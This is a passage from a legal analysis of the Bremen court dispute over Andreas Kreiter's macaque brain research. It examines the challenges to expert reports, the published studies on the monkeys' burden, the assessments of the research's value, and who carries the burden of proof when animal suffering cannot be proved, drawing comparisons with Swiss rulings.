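Under German law, an expert can be rejected if a reasonable person in the other party's position would have objective grounds to doubt her impartiality, even without proof that she is actually biased. In 2024 the judges relied on her post as the association's managing director for public relations. The authority pointed out that she had taken up this post only in January 2024, after signing her report on 12 August 2023. In 2026 the court therefore looked at the earlier period. She had already worked for the association as a policy officer,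 and by May 2023 the German parliament's lobby register listed her among the employees who represented the association's interests.

The authority cited a Berlin ruling on whiplash injuries, under which an expert is not biased merely because his professional opinion tends to help one side. The judges distinguished this case because they objected to the expert's rejection of parliament's decision to permit animal experiments under certain conditions, not to her views as a primate researcher. From Kreiter's point of view, there was reason to fear that she would rate the burden on the monkeys as high as possible so that the experiments would fail the legal test.

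The authority also argued that her observations remained usable even if her conclusions did not, since nobody had shown the observations to be wrong. The court accepted that the size of an enclosure or a monkey's date of birth requires no interpretation. But her rating depended mainly on the animals' behaviour, which an observer has to interpret. Two people may disagree, for example, about whether a monkey in a chair is resting or has given up.

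This reasoning is sound, but it disqualifies a specialist who campaigns against all animal experiments and would not disqualify a scientist who performs them, because the scientist does not reject the law. The court also lost the kind of evidence it gives particular weight to. If the authority had filmed the visit, a second specialist could have assessed the same behaviour.

The authority then commissioned a pathologist to report on tissue findings from five of Kreiter's macaques that had since died. She described the operations and the resulting changes to the animals' heads, which nobody disputed. She thought these changes could have been painful, but could not say whether the animals had been in pain. To judge that, she would have needed clinical findings, observations of their behaviour, information about the medication they had received, and findings from outside the head.

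Her caution weakened the authority's case. A lesion proves damage, which is one form of harm, but a vet cannot tell from the lesion alone how long it hurt or whether painkillers helped.

The judges in the Bremen case did not find that the monkeys suffer only moderately. In 2024 they wrote that the commissioner's report might give a court reason to re-examine the 2012 rating in the main case, and Doctors Against Animal Experiments also noted after that order that the rating could change there. The German Animal Welfare Federation's *Scandalous decision allows monkey experiments in Bremen to continue* accused the court of having "simply swept off the table" scientific reports that proved high stress, but this does not fit the reasons the judges gave.

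### What researchers have measured in macaques

Several published studies have measured how macaques respond to procedures like those in Bremen, and one used Kreiter's animals. *Blood Analysis of Laboratory Macaca mulatta Used for Neuroscience Research* (Wegener, Oh and colleagues, 2021), which Kreiter co-authored, evaluated 248 blood samples taken from 39 male rhesus monkeys between 2006 and 2020. The aim was to find out whether procedures that seem harmless in the short term do more damage over the years.

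The researchers looked for chronic inflammation caused by implants, kidney values that would indicate too little fluid, and signs of stress from laboratory work. They left out 66 blood samples that vets had taken for medical reasons, for example after surgery, which left 182 from routine checks. Of these, 32 were taken before the monkeys had an implant or started laboratory work, 52 in the first three years afterwards, and 98 in later years. An independent commercial laboratory analysed the blood.

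Wegener and colleagues also used more than 2,000 score sheets from an outside vet, who usually visited without notice. He gave each monkey 0 to 3 points for each of 11 features, including its coat, weight, movement and behaviour towards other monkeys and staff. A total of four points marked the start of a mild disturbance. Wegener and colleagues found no statistical evidence of cumulative effects from implants, fluid control, laboratory work or their combination.

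This is the most direct published evidence on the Bremen animals, and it supports Kreiter. The comparison with samples taken before the monkeys had implants is a particular strength. But Kreiter had an obvious interest in the result, and a vet who regularly visited the animals co-wrote the paper. Leaving out the medical samples prevents a passing illness from distorting the averages, but it also removes the monkeys' worst periods. Monkeys that left the project early could not supply later samples, so those samples may overrepresent the monkeys that coped well.

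The measurements also cover some burdens better than others. A blood test can reveal inflammation or dehydration but is less suited to detecting boredom or frustration. The vet sometimes could not score a feature because the monkey was in a laboratory session, so the sheets are better evidence of how the animals behave in their enclosure than of how they experience the chair.

The study also describes how the team now fits the implant in two operations. In the first, it fixes a thin layer of bone cement to the skull and closes most of the skin over it. Over about four weeks, the skin draws back and attaches firmly around the edge, which reduces the risk of infection. The team then mounts the head holder and the recording chamber in the second operation. A scoring method that adds points for every further operation could rate this gentler technique as the greater burden.

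Implanted head posts do not always last. *Individually customisable non-invasive head immobilisation system for non-human primates* (2016) describes the development and testing of a non-surgical alternative, using seven male macaques in Britain. Two of them had earlier been fitted with head posts that became unstable, and staff had removed one after seven months and the other after four years. Two animals are too few to show how often implants fail, but the paper is still legally relevant because severity is graded on the assumption that researchers use every suitable technique to reduce suffering. If a removable device held the head steadily enough for Kreiter's recordings, he would have to explain why he still needed a bolt, although the device would not replace the openings for the electrodes.

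Thirst has been the other main subject of dispute. *Physiological, Behavioral, and Scientific Impact of Different Fluid Control Protocols* (2016) compared two ways of restricting fluid in rhesus macaques. Neither harmed the animals physically, and the effects on behaviour were limited. The authors concluded that fluid control has much less impact than many people suppose. The monkeys also worked better under stricter control, which gives researchers a reason to choose it. These results make it harder to treat thirst alone as severe, but they don't settle how thirst, surgery and long sessions affect a monkey in combination.

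Researchers have also used hormones to study everyday stress. *Assessment of stress responses in rhesus macaques* (2018), a study by a team at the German Primate Centre, measured the stress hormone cortisol in the saliva of 16 male macaques aged 4 to 11. The animals took part in brain research with implants, chair training and fluid control. Saliva sampling avoids the use of a needle, which could itself cause stress and distort the result. But a hormone level, like a blood value, needs interpretation before anyone can derive a severity grade from it.

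Another approach is to let the monkeys choose. *Choice-based severity scale (CSS)* criticises severity ratings that depend on human assumptions about what animals feel. In the study, three male macaques chose between two conditions, one of which was a task in a typical neuroscience laboratory setup. The measure is the amount of reward needed to outweigh the less attractive condition. If, hypothetically, a monkey chose the laboratory over an alternative only when it got three times as much juice there, the laboratory would be worse for that monkey, by an amount that researchers could compare with other conditions.

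This comes closer than the other methods to the animal's own view. But it only compares conditions with each other, so a court would still have to decide where moderate suffering ends and severe suffering begins. A monkey can show that it dislikes the chair today, but it cannot weigh up an operation or several years of use in experiments in advance.

Together, the studies make it less likely that the monkeys suffer constant, obvious physical harm. But years of moderate burdens could still amount to a severe one under the directive, especially if the burden is mainly psychological. An expert in the main case would have to combine such measurements with records of the individual Bremen animals.

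### What makes basic research important

The law offers even less guidance on the value of research. The directive grades the severity of suffering, but neither it nor German law has a corresponding scale for the importance of research, so courts have no set standard for how much knowledge makes up for a moderate burden.

The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen set out criteria ranging from conceivable uses to publications and grants, so an expert at least knows what to look at. In Kreiter's case, the expert would first have to ask what doctors or engineers might do with a better understanding of how nerve cells coordinate their activity. The expert also has to consider the time until a practical use, but judge it against the usual pace of basic research, since a twenty-year wait that might be a serious weakness in a drug trial might be quite normal for a theory of attention.

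Judges can use a group's publications, citations and grants to draw on the opinion of other specialists without having to assess the neuroscience themselves. Raspé considers such a record weak evidence for the value of a particular experiment, and adds that money often goes to research that promises an economic return. The funding criticism is weaker for public grants awarded after scientific review than for industry money.

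Ärzte gegen Tierversuche objects that nobody has demonstrated any benefit from Kreiter's experiments. The group concedes that no other method could directly replace them, but argues that this does not justify them. It gives the example of testing how far a frog can jump after its legs have been amputated, an experiment that also has no alternative and is plainly unjustified. The court agrees that the lack of an alternative is not enough, but it asks for a possible benefit and an assessment of how likely and important that benefit is, whereas the group demands proof.

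### Three reports on Kreiter's research

The health authority has commissioned three reports with something substantial to say about the value of this work. Two of them supported Kreiter.

| Report | What the expert was to examine | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | The possible scientific and social benefit of the project that Kreiter had proposed in 2008 | A significant advance in understanding the healthy and diseased brain, and in developing diagnosis and treatment |
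| December 2022 | Whether experiments on humans could replace those on monkeys | The findings are very likely to be relevant to the human brain and to clinical uses |
| October 2024 | The importance of the project that Kreiter proposed in 2023 | The findings do not carry over well to other mental functions or to the human brain |

The 2011 expert analysed Kreiter's publications and called his programme unique at the time of the application. The Higher Administrative Court drew on this report when it rated the research highly.

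The 2022 report was mainly about alternatives. Its author explained that doctors can record from inside a human brain only while treating seriously ill patients, whose clinical needs determine where the electrodes go and how long they stay. He also wrote that basic research on primates had led to several successful treatments, and that Kreiter's questions would probably improve understanding of fundamental brain processes. These opinions support the usefulness of the research but are not a full assessment of the project.

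Another expert on alternatives, whose report the authority used for its 2023 refusal, was much more critical. He noted that only 1.7 percent of current research papers on neuroscience and cognition used or mentioned primates, and thought it hard to argue that Kreiter's aim required them. The court replied that a figure for the whole field does not show whether Kreiter's question can be answered without monkeys. The expert also listed Kreiter's journals and average citations per year but did not compare them with those of other scientists.

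The judges found his 32-page report hard to follow. It had no contents page or sections, mixed facts with opinions and raised many questions that it did not answer. He had also gone far beyond his task by assessing the animals' suffering, interpreting the law and recommending that the authority refuse the permit. Another report, by a philosopher who was also a vet, evaluated the authority's other reports and so had the same defects. The philosopher had also tried to decide whether the experiment was ethically justifiable, which is a legal question for the court.

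After the 2024 order, the authority finally commissioned a report on the importance of the research. According to the files, the prospective expert wrote on 19 July 2024 that he had ethical reservations about studying general mental functions in living monkeys, but could do the work if the authority considered this attitude suitable. Three days later the authority thanked him for his assessment, said it had met with "open ears", and gave him the job.

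He sent a draft in September. The authority told him that it was being very well received, and its copy has coloured markings on passages about ethics, alternatives to animal use and the characteristics of rhesus monkeys. On 13 October he submitted the signed version, explaining that he had rearranged the text slightly and deleted all explicit ethical remarks without changing his assessment. The judges thought it obvious that the two sides had agreed on the changes, although the files contain no record of a conversation about them.

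Courts normally give more weight to reports commissioned by an authority than to those from a party to the case, because the authority must investigate impartially and also look for facts that favour the applicant. The court considered this report closer to a party's own document because the authority had helped shape it. It also cited a September 2023 memo in which the authority wrote that its choice of experts focused on including organisations critical of animal experiments, so that they would feel heard and valued. To assess the importance of the research, the authority had approached only scientists suggested by one such organisation.

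Removing the ethical remarks was not improper in itself, because the expert's task was to assess the science and a report without his moral opinions might have been better. But the authority already knew from the first order that an expert who exceeds his task can appear biased. The judges suspected that the authority had wanted to make the report look more convincing without making it more impartial. They did not decide whether the expert himself was biased.

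The gaps in the report would have been a problem even without this correspondence. The authority had not told the expert about the 2011 and 2022 reports, so he did not explain why he judged the usefulness of the research so differently. Thirteen years of scientific progress might explain a lower ranking of Kreiter's publications, but they are less likely to explain the disagreement about whether findings from macaques apply to people, since the 2022 report was less than two years old.

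The authority had also asked him to consider outside funding but had apparently given him no information about it. He pointed this out in his draft and again in the final version, where he wrote that he could add nothing definite about the funding. Nothing in the files shows that the authority then asked Kreiter for the figures.

None of this proves that the research is as important as it seemed in 2011. The court found only that the critical report was not enough by itself to decide the question. A new expert with access to all the earlier reports, the funding records and Kreiter's recent publications might still give the research the same low rating.

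### Could the Zurich rating fill the gap?

In the first interim proceedings, the authority also cited the 2009 Swiss judgment on the learning project to support its strict view of basic research, because its own reports had failed to convince the court. The Bremen judges replied that the Swiss court's low rating of the benefit was clearly an assessment of one particular project, regardless of the similarities between Swiss and German law.

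In the second proceedings, the authority focused on suffering. It argued that the burden on a monkey varies less from case to case than a project's importance does, so the Swiss grade 3 was at least an indication that Kreiter's monkeys also suffer severely.

The argument has some merit, because a finding about how macaques cope with a chair could be useful in another laboratory. But no Swiss court had made such a finding itself, and the Bremen judges noted that the evidence was divided when the health directorate chose grade 3. They concluded that the Swiss ruling could not make up for the lack of a suitable expert assessment of Kreiter's own monkeys.

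## Who carries the risk when suffering cannot be proved?

The monkeys have mostly carried the risk of unproved suffering in Bremen, but the researchers carried it in Zurich in 2009, because the courts let the health directorate's higher severity grade stand although specialists disagreed about it. Some legal scholars want a general rule that doubt about an animal's suffering counts in the animal's favour. The courts have not adopted that rule in either dispute.

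### When the evidence settles nothing

The burden of proof can mean either the duty to produce evidence or the risk of losing if the judges remain undecided after all the evidence is in. In a German permit dispute, the duty matters less than in an ordinary lawsuit, because the authority must investigate the facts itself and the court can appoint experts. The risk always remains, because the court must rule against one side even when the evidence leaves it undecided, a situation lawyers call a *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear").

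A stricter rule applies if a monkey's lasting suffering is considerable. The burden of proof matters only when the experts fail to convince the judges either way, and it then decides whether the suffering counts as considerable. The judges treat the suffering as less than considerable if the authority carries the burden. If the researcher carries it, they treat the suffering as considerable, and he must show that his research is outstandingly important.

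The German Animal Welfare Act does not clearly assign this risk. DJGT, a society of lawyers for animal protection law, pointed out in a statement on animal experiments that section 8 required documentary proof of some conditions, such as the project leader's qualifications. For others, including ethical justifiability, the applicant only had to set out a case that they were met. These rules cover what the applicant must submit, but not who loses if the judges cannot decide whether a condition is met.

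Since 2021 the conditions must actually be met. In Verwaltungsgericht Bremen's *5 V 3101/25* (2026), the second interim order in the current dispute, the judges wrote that the new wording mainly determines how closely authorities and courts check an application. They did not read it to mean that any remaining doubt now counts against the applicant, though taken literally it could mean that.

### Was there any doubt in 2012?

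Raspé argues that the Higher Administrative Court faced a *non liquet* in 2012, a question the evidence could not settle. As she reads the expert reports, none could rule out considerable suffering in the monkeys, and none convinced the court that it occurred. The judges resolved the doubt in favour of research freedom. She concludes that, under this judgment, research freedom prevails over animal protection until someone proves the suffering beyond doubt.

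But if the judges were convinced that the burden was moderate at most, they had no doubt to resolve. Flade's account of the hearing, *Berufungsverhandlung im Prozess gegen die Universität Bremen*, supports this reading. The court explained that the long dispute had produced enough empirical material to assess the burden, and it ruled out a considerable burden, partly because nursing and scientific staff looked after the animals so closely. Flade disliked the result and had little reason to overstate how firm the finding was. The University of Bremen, which had an interest in the outcome, also announced that the court had confirmed a moderate burden.

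The written judgment sounds less firm. The experts found no signs of a considerable burden, which is weaker than finding evidence that there was none. At the hearing, Kreiter's side had argued that suffering animals must behave abnormally, and that macaques adapt so well that they are ideal for such experiments. The authority replied that animals often suffer in silence.

How much the absence of signs proves depends on which side was right about how often severely suffering macaques show them. In a hypothetical case, the judges start by giving a 50 percent chance that a monkey is suffering severely, and monkeys that are not suffering severely never show signs. If nine out of ten severely suffering macaques show signs, finding none lowers the probability of severe suffering to about 9 percent. If only half of them do, it falls to 33 percent. A court could reasonably rule out severe suffering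 at 9 percent, but doing so at 33 percent would be hard to justify.

The 2012 judgment therefore probably rested on a finding about the monkeys rather than a rule about doubt. Raspé's objection still applies to how the judges reached that finding, since they may have accepted the absence of signs of suffering too readily.

Her description fits the recent interim orders better. In 2026 the judges assumed a moderate burden without ruling out a worse one, so the monkeys already in use carry the risk that their suffering is severe. For the new monkeys, the court put the risk of delay on Kreiter by not yet allowing him to operate on them.

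### When in doubt, for the animal

The proposed rule is called *in dubio pro animale*, "when in doubt, for the animal", by analogy with the rule that a criminal court must acquit if it still doubts the defendant's guilt. Raspé names several supporters, citing Gruber's 2006 work on legal protection for non-human life, Stucki's 2012 work on animals as legal subjects, and the 2014 edition of the legal opinion that Peters wrote with Stucki.

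Raspé's main argument is that animal suffering is inherently hard to prove. An animal cannot say unambiguously what it feels, and science may not yet have methods to demonstrate severe suffering where it exists. If the animals' side has to prove the suffering, legal protection fails in these cases. She also argues that the words "ethically justifiable" refer to ethical animal protection, which includes animals in people's moral judgments and protects them for their own sake.

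Another reason for such a rule is that Kreiter controls the evidence. He has the animals, the laboratory and the records, and he gave the state animal protection commissioner the data for her report. If unresolved doubt counted against him, he would have more reason to film the sessions in the chair or let independent specialists observe them.

Raspé's version of the rule is narrower than the Latin phrase suggests. The authority or court must first use every available means to clarify the facts, then weigh the animals' suffering against the importance of the research with an open mind. If the result is still open, the animal wins only if a human in its place would also win. She seems to have changed her mind, because a footnote lists her own 2013 book among works that take a different view of the rule.

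### Thirst and a fixed head

Raspé thinks a comparison with humans is especially appropriate for fluid restriction and head fixation, but she does not apply her test step by step to either.

Investigation could remove much of the doubt about whether thirst physically harms macaques, but how a macaque experiences having to work for its water remains an open question. At the 2012 hearing, Kreiter's side called the water restriction completely unproblematic because the animals could drink freely when there were no experiments and were then on "holiday". According to Flade, the word caused some indignation among the spectators. The authority considered the restriction a massive interference with the animals' natural drinking behaviour. Free access to water later helps a monkey recover, but it is little evidence of how the monkey felt while it was thirsty.

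The effects of head fixation are harder to measure, and a specialist would have to observe the sessions themselves.

If the weighing is still undecided, the judges have to imagine a human in the monkey's place. They could ask whether a researcher may restrict a person's water and bolt her head in place for basic research without her consent. The answer would be no even if doctors had proved that she suffered only mildly, because people have a right not to be used in this way. Judges who ask this question therefore give the monkey the benefit of a human right and will decide every doubtful case in its favor.

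The judges could also use the comparison only to fill the gap in the facts, by asking how much suffering they would assume in a person who could not speak, was thirsty and had her head fixed for hours. Many people would probably assume considerable suffering. Kreiter would then have to meet the stricter rule for lasting or recurring suffering, but could still get a permit if his research was outstandingly important and justified the burden.

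Raspé's wording suggests the first approach, because she asks how the weighing itself would turn out for a human. Her remarks about pain fit the second better. The second is also easier to reconcile with the Animal Welfare Act, which allows researchers to do things to animals that nobody may do to people.

### What speaks against the rule

One objection is that the rule could turn the permit system into a near-ban, since a researcher can hardly prove that an awake animal does not suffer considerably. Raspé acknowledges that reversing the burden of proof would raise the question of whether the permit could still be a bound decision, or whether the law might instead amount to a ban with exemptions. She concedes that the current Act clearly provides for a bound decision.

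The more proof the courts demand, the closer the rule would come to a ban. If judges need to be persuaded but not certain, good records of the animals' health and behaviour may be enough, as they apparently were in 2012. The rule would make little difference to experiments in which the animal is anaesthetised throughout and never wakes, because there is less doubt about what it feels.

In Bremen, a simple version of the rule would have let the health authority benefit from its own mistakes, because its reports were so flawed that they left the severity of the burden on the animals open. Raspé's version avoids this because it applies only after every means of clarification has been exhausted. For the same reason, it could not have decided the interim proceedings, in which the judges had no time to obtain their own report.

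Thorough clarification also takes time. A 2020 European Commission report found that 79 percent of permit procedures in Germany took longer than the law allows. Gärditz, the law professor who warned of a "total revision" of science in his comment on the 2012 judgment, later cited the report and pointed out that the delays also hold up young scientists whose own research requires animal experiments. But he accepts that efforts to improve animal welfare are more than a bureaucratic burden, because animal welfare is a legitimate aim in both EU and German law.

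A more fundamental objection is that the state would restrict a basic right because of unproved suffering. Permit systems in other fields also restrict people because of unproved risks. Sprecher explains that manufacturers must have medicines and chemicals tested for safety before selling them. If the tests don't show whether a drug is safe, the company cannot sell it, although it too has a basic right to do business.

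The comparison only partly supports a rule of doubt, because a statute can restrict business more easily than research. Parliament has also not written such a rule into the Animal Welfare Act, so a court would have to derive one from Article 20a and the requirement that experiments be ethically justifiable.

Comparing monkeys with humans may also lead people to attribute feelings to a monkey that it does not have, as the Bremen courts have warned. Kreiter's lawyer said that being branded with a hot iron would hurt him much more than it hurts a horse. Raspé agrees that humans and animals are not comparable in every respect, but replies that two people may also feel the same thing differently. The comparison can also make a burden seem lighter than it is. Unlike a macaque, a thirsty human volunteer knows why she cannot drink and that she can stop the experiment.

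### Does research come first?

Gärditz would resolve doubt the other way. He gives research freedom, as an individual right, relative priority over the state's task of protecting animals, meaning that a sufficiently strong animal protection interest can still override it. This fits the familiar idea that the state must justify interfering with a basic right, rather than the individual having to justify using it. If the state cannot show that the monkeys suffer severely, it has not justified that part of its case.

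Raspé replies that if a basic right still comes first whenever a case is difficult, the 2002 amendment has no effect in the cases for which parliament made it. In an earlier ruling on the slaughter of animals without stunning, the Federal Constitutional Court, by her account, refused to weigh animal protection against religious freedom because animal protection lacked constitutional rank. This ruling helped the amendment to pass. She argues that constitutional animal protection becomes a "toothless tiger" when this priority for basic rights is combined with the difficulty of proving suffering.

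Her conclusion goes too far, because an authority with good evidence can still win, as the Cologne ruling on mice shows. But she is right that giving research priority would harm animals most where their suffering is hardest to prove.

Equal rank also does not settle which interest should prevail when the facts are unclear. The argument that the amendment gave animal protection equal rank therefore counts against a standing priority for research, but does not establish a rule in favour of the animal. In the current dispute, the health authority went further and argued that parliament in principle gives animal protection greater weight than basic research. The Basic Law does not rank either above the other.

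### Latitude as a hidden rule of doubt

Specialists disagreed about whether the Zurich learning project belonged in severity grade 2 or grade 3. The cantonal administrative court and the Bundesgericht let grade 3 stand because it was within the health directorate's discretion, so they did not need a rule for resolving doubt about the grade.

The directorate's latitude therefore had the same effect as a rule for resolving doubt. Where the evidence supported either grade, the directorate's choice stood, and the researchers carried the risk that it was too high. The directorate could also have chosen grade 2, as the veterinary office had, and the courts would probably have accepted that, so the latitude did not inherently favour the animals. The higher grade may not have been decisive, because the administrative court had added that even at grade 2 the benefit of the research would not necessarily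 have outweighed the burden on the animals.

Official descriptions of Swiss law sound more favourable to animals. According to *Güterabwägung bei Tierversuchen*, the law starts from a general ban on animal experiments so that authorities can weigh the interests. *Rechtliche Betrachtung zur Unerlässlichkeit von Tierversuchen und den Bewilligungsvoraussetzungen*, a 2025 leaflet from the federal veterinary office (BLV), explains that authorities must approve as few burdensome experiments as possible. Neither principle determines whether an uncertain burden belongs in grade 2 or grade 3.

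In practice, who carries the risk depends heavily on the commission. In *Problematic Aspects of the Composition of the Cantonal Animal Experimentation Committees*, Rüttimann (2024) writes that these bodies play a key role in the permit procedure and considers their composition unbalanced. In both Zurich projects with awake macaques, the commission chose grade 3 by six votes to five, so one changed vote would have produced a majority for a lower grade.

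| Decision | What was uncertain | How the court dealt with it | Who carried the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremen, 2010 | What the monkeys experience | Ordered the authority to investigate and decide again | The monkeys, since the experiments continued meanwhile |
| Bremen, 2012 | Possibly whether the burden was considerable | Ruled out a considerable burden | The monkeys, if Raspé is right that doubt remained |
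| Bremen, 2024 and 2026 | Whether the burden is severe, and how important the research is | Compared the consequences of wrongly allowing and wrongly stopping | The monkeys already in use; Kreiter for operations on new ones |
| Zurich, 2009 | Whether the burden was grade 2 or 3 | Accepted the directorate's grade 3 | The researchers |
| Zurich, 2017 | Whether the benefit justified a grade 3 burden | Accepted the authorities' decision to grant the permit | The monkeys |

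German courts review the animals' burden in full, so they cannot accept an authority's grade just because it is defensible. In 2026, however, the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen noted that specialists may have no generally accepted standard for assessing an animal's total burden. It cited a 2018 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court about the danger that wind turbines pose to red kites. That decision allows a court that has reached the limits of scientific knowledge to rely on the authority's assessment if it is plausible.

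The Bremen judges have not applied this to the macaques, and so far the authority's reports have not persuaded them. But if a court-appointed expert confirmed in the main case that no accepted method exists, a better-reasoned severe rating from the authority might stand even though nobody could prove it correct. Kreiter would then carry the risk of doubt, as the Zurich researchers did.
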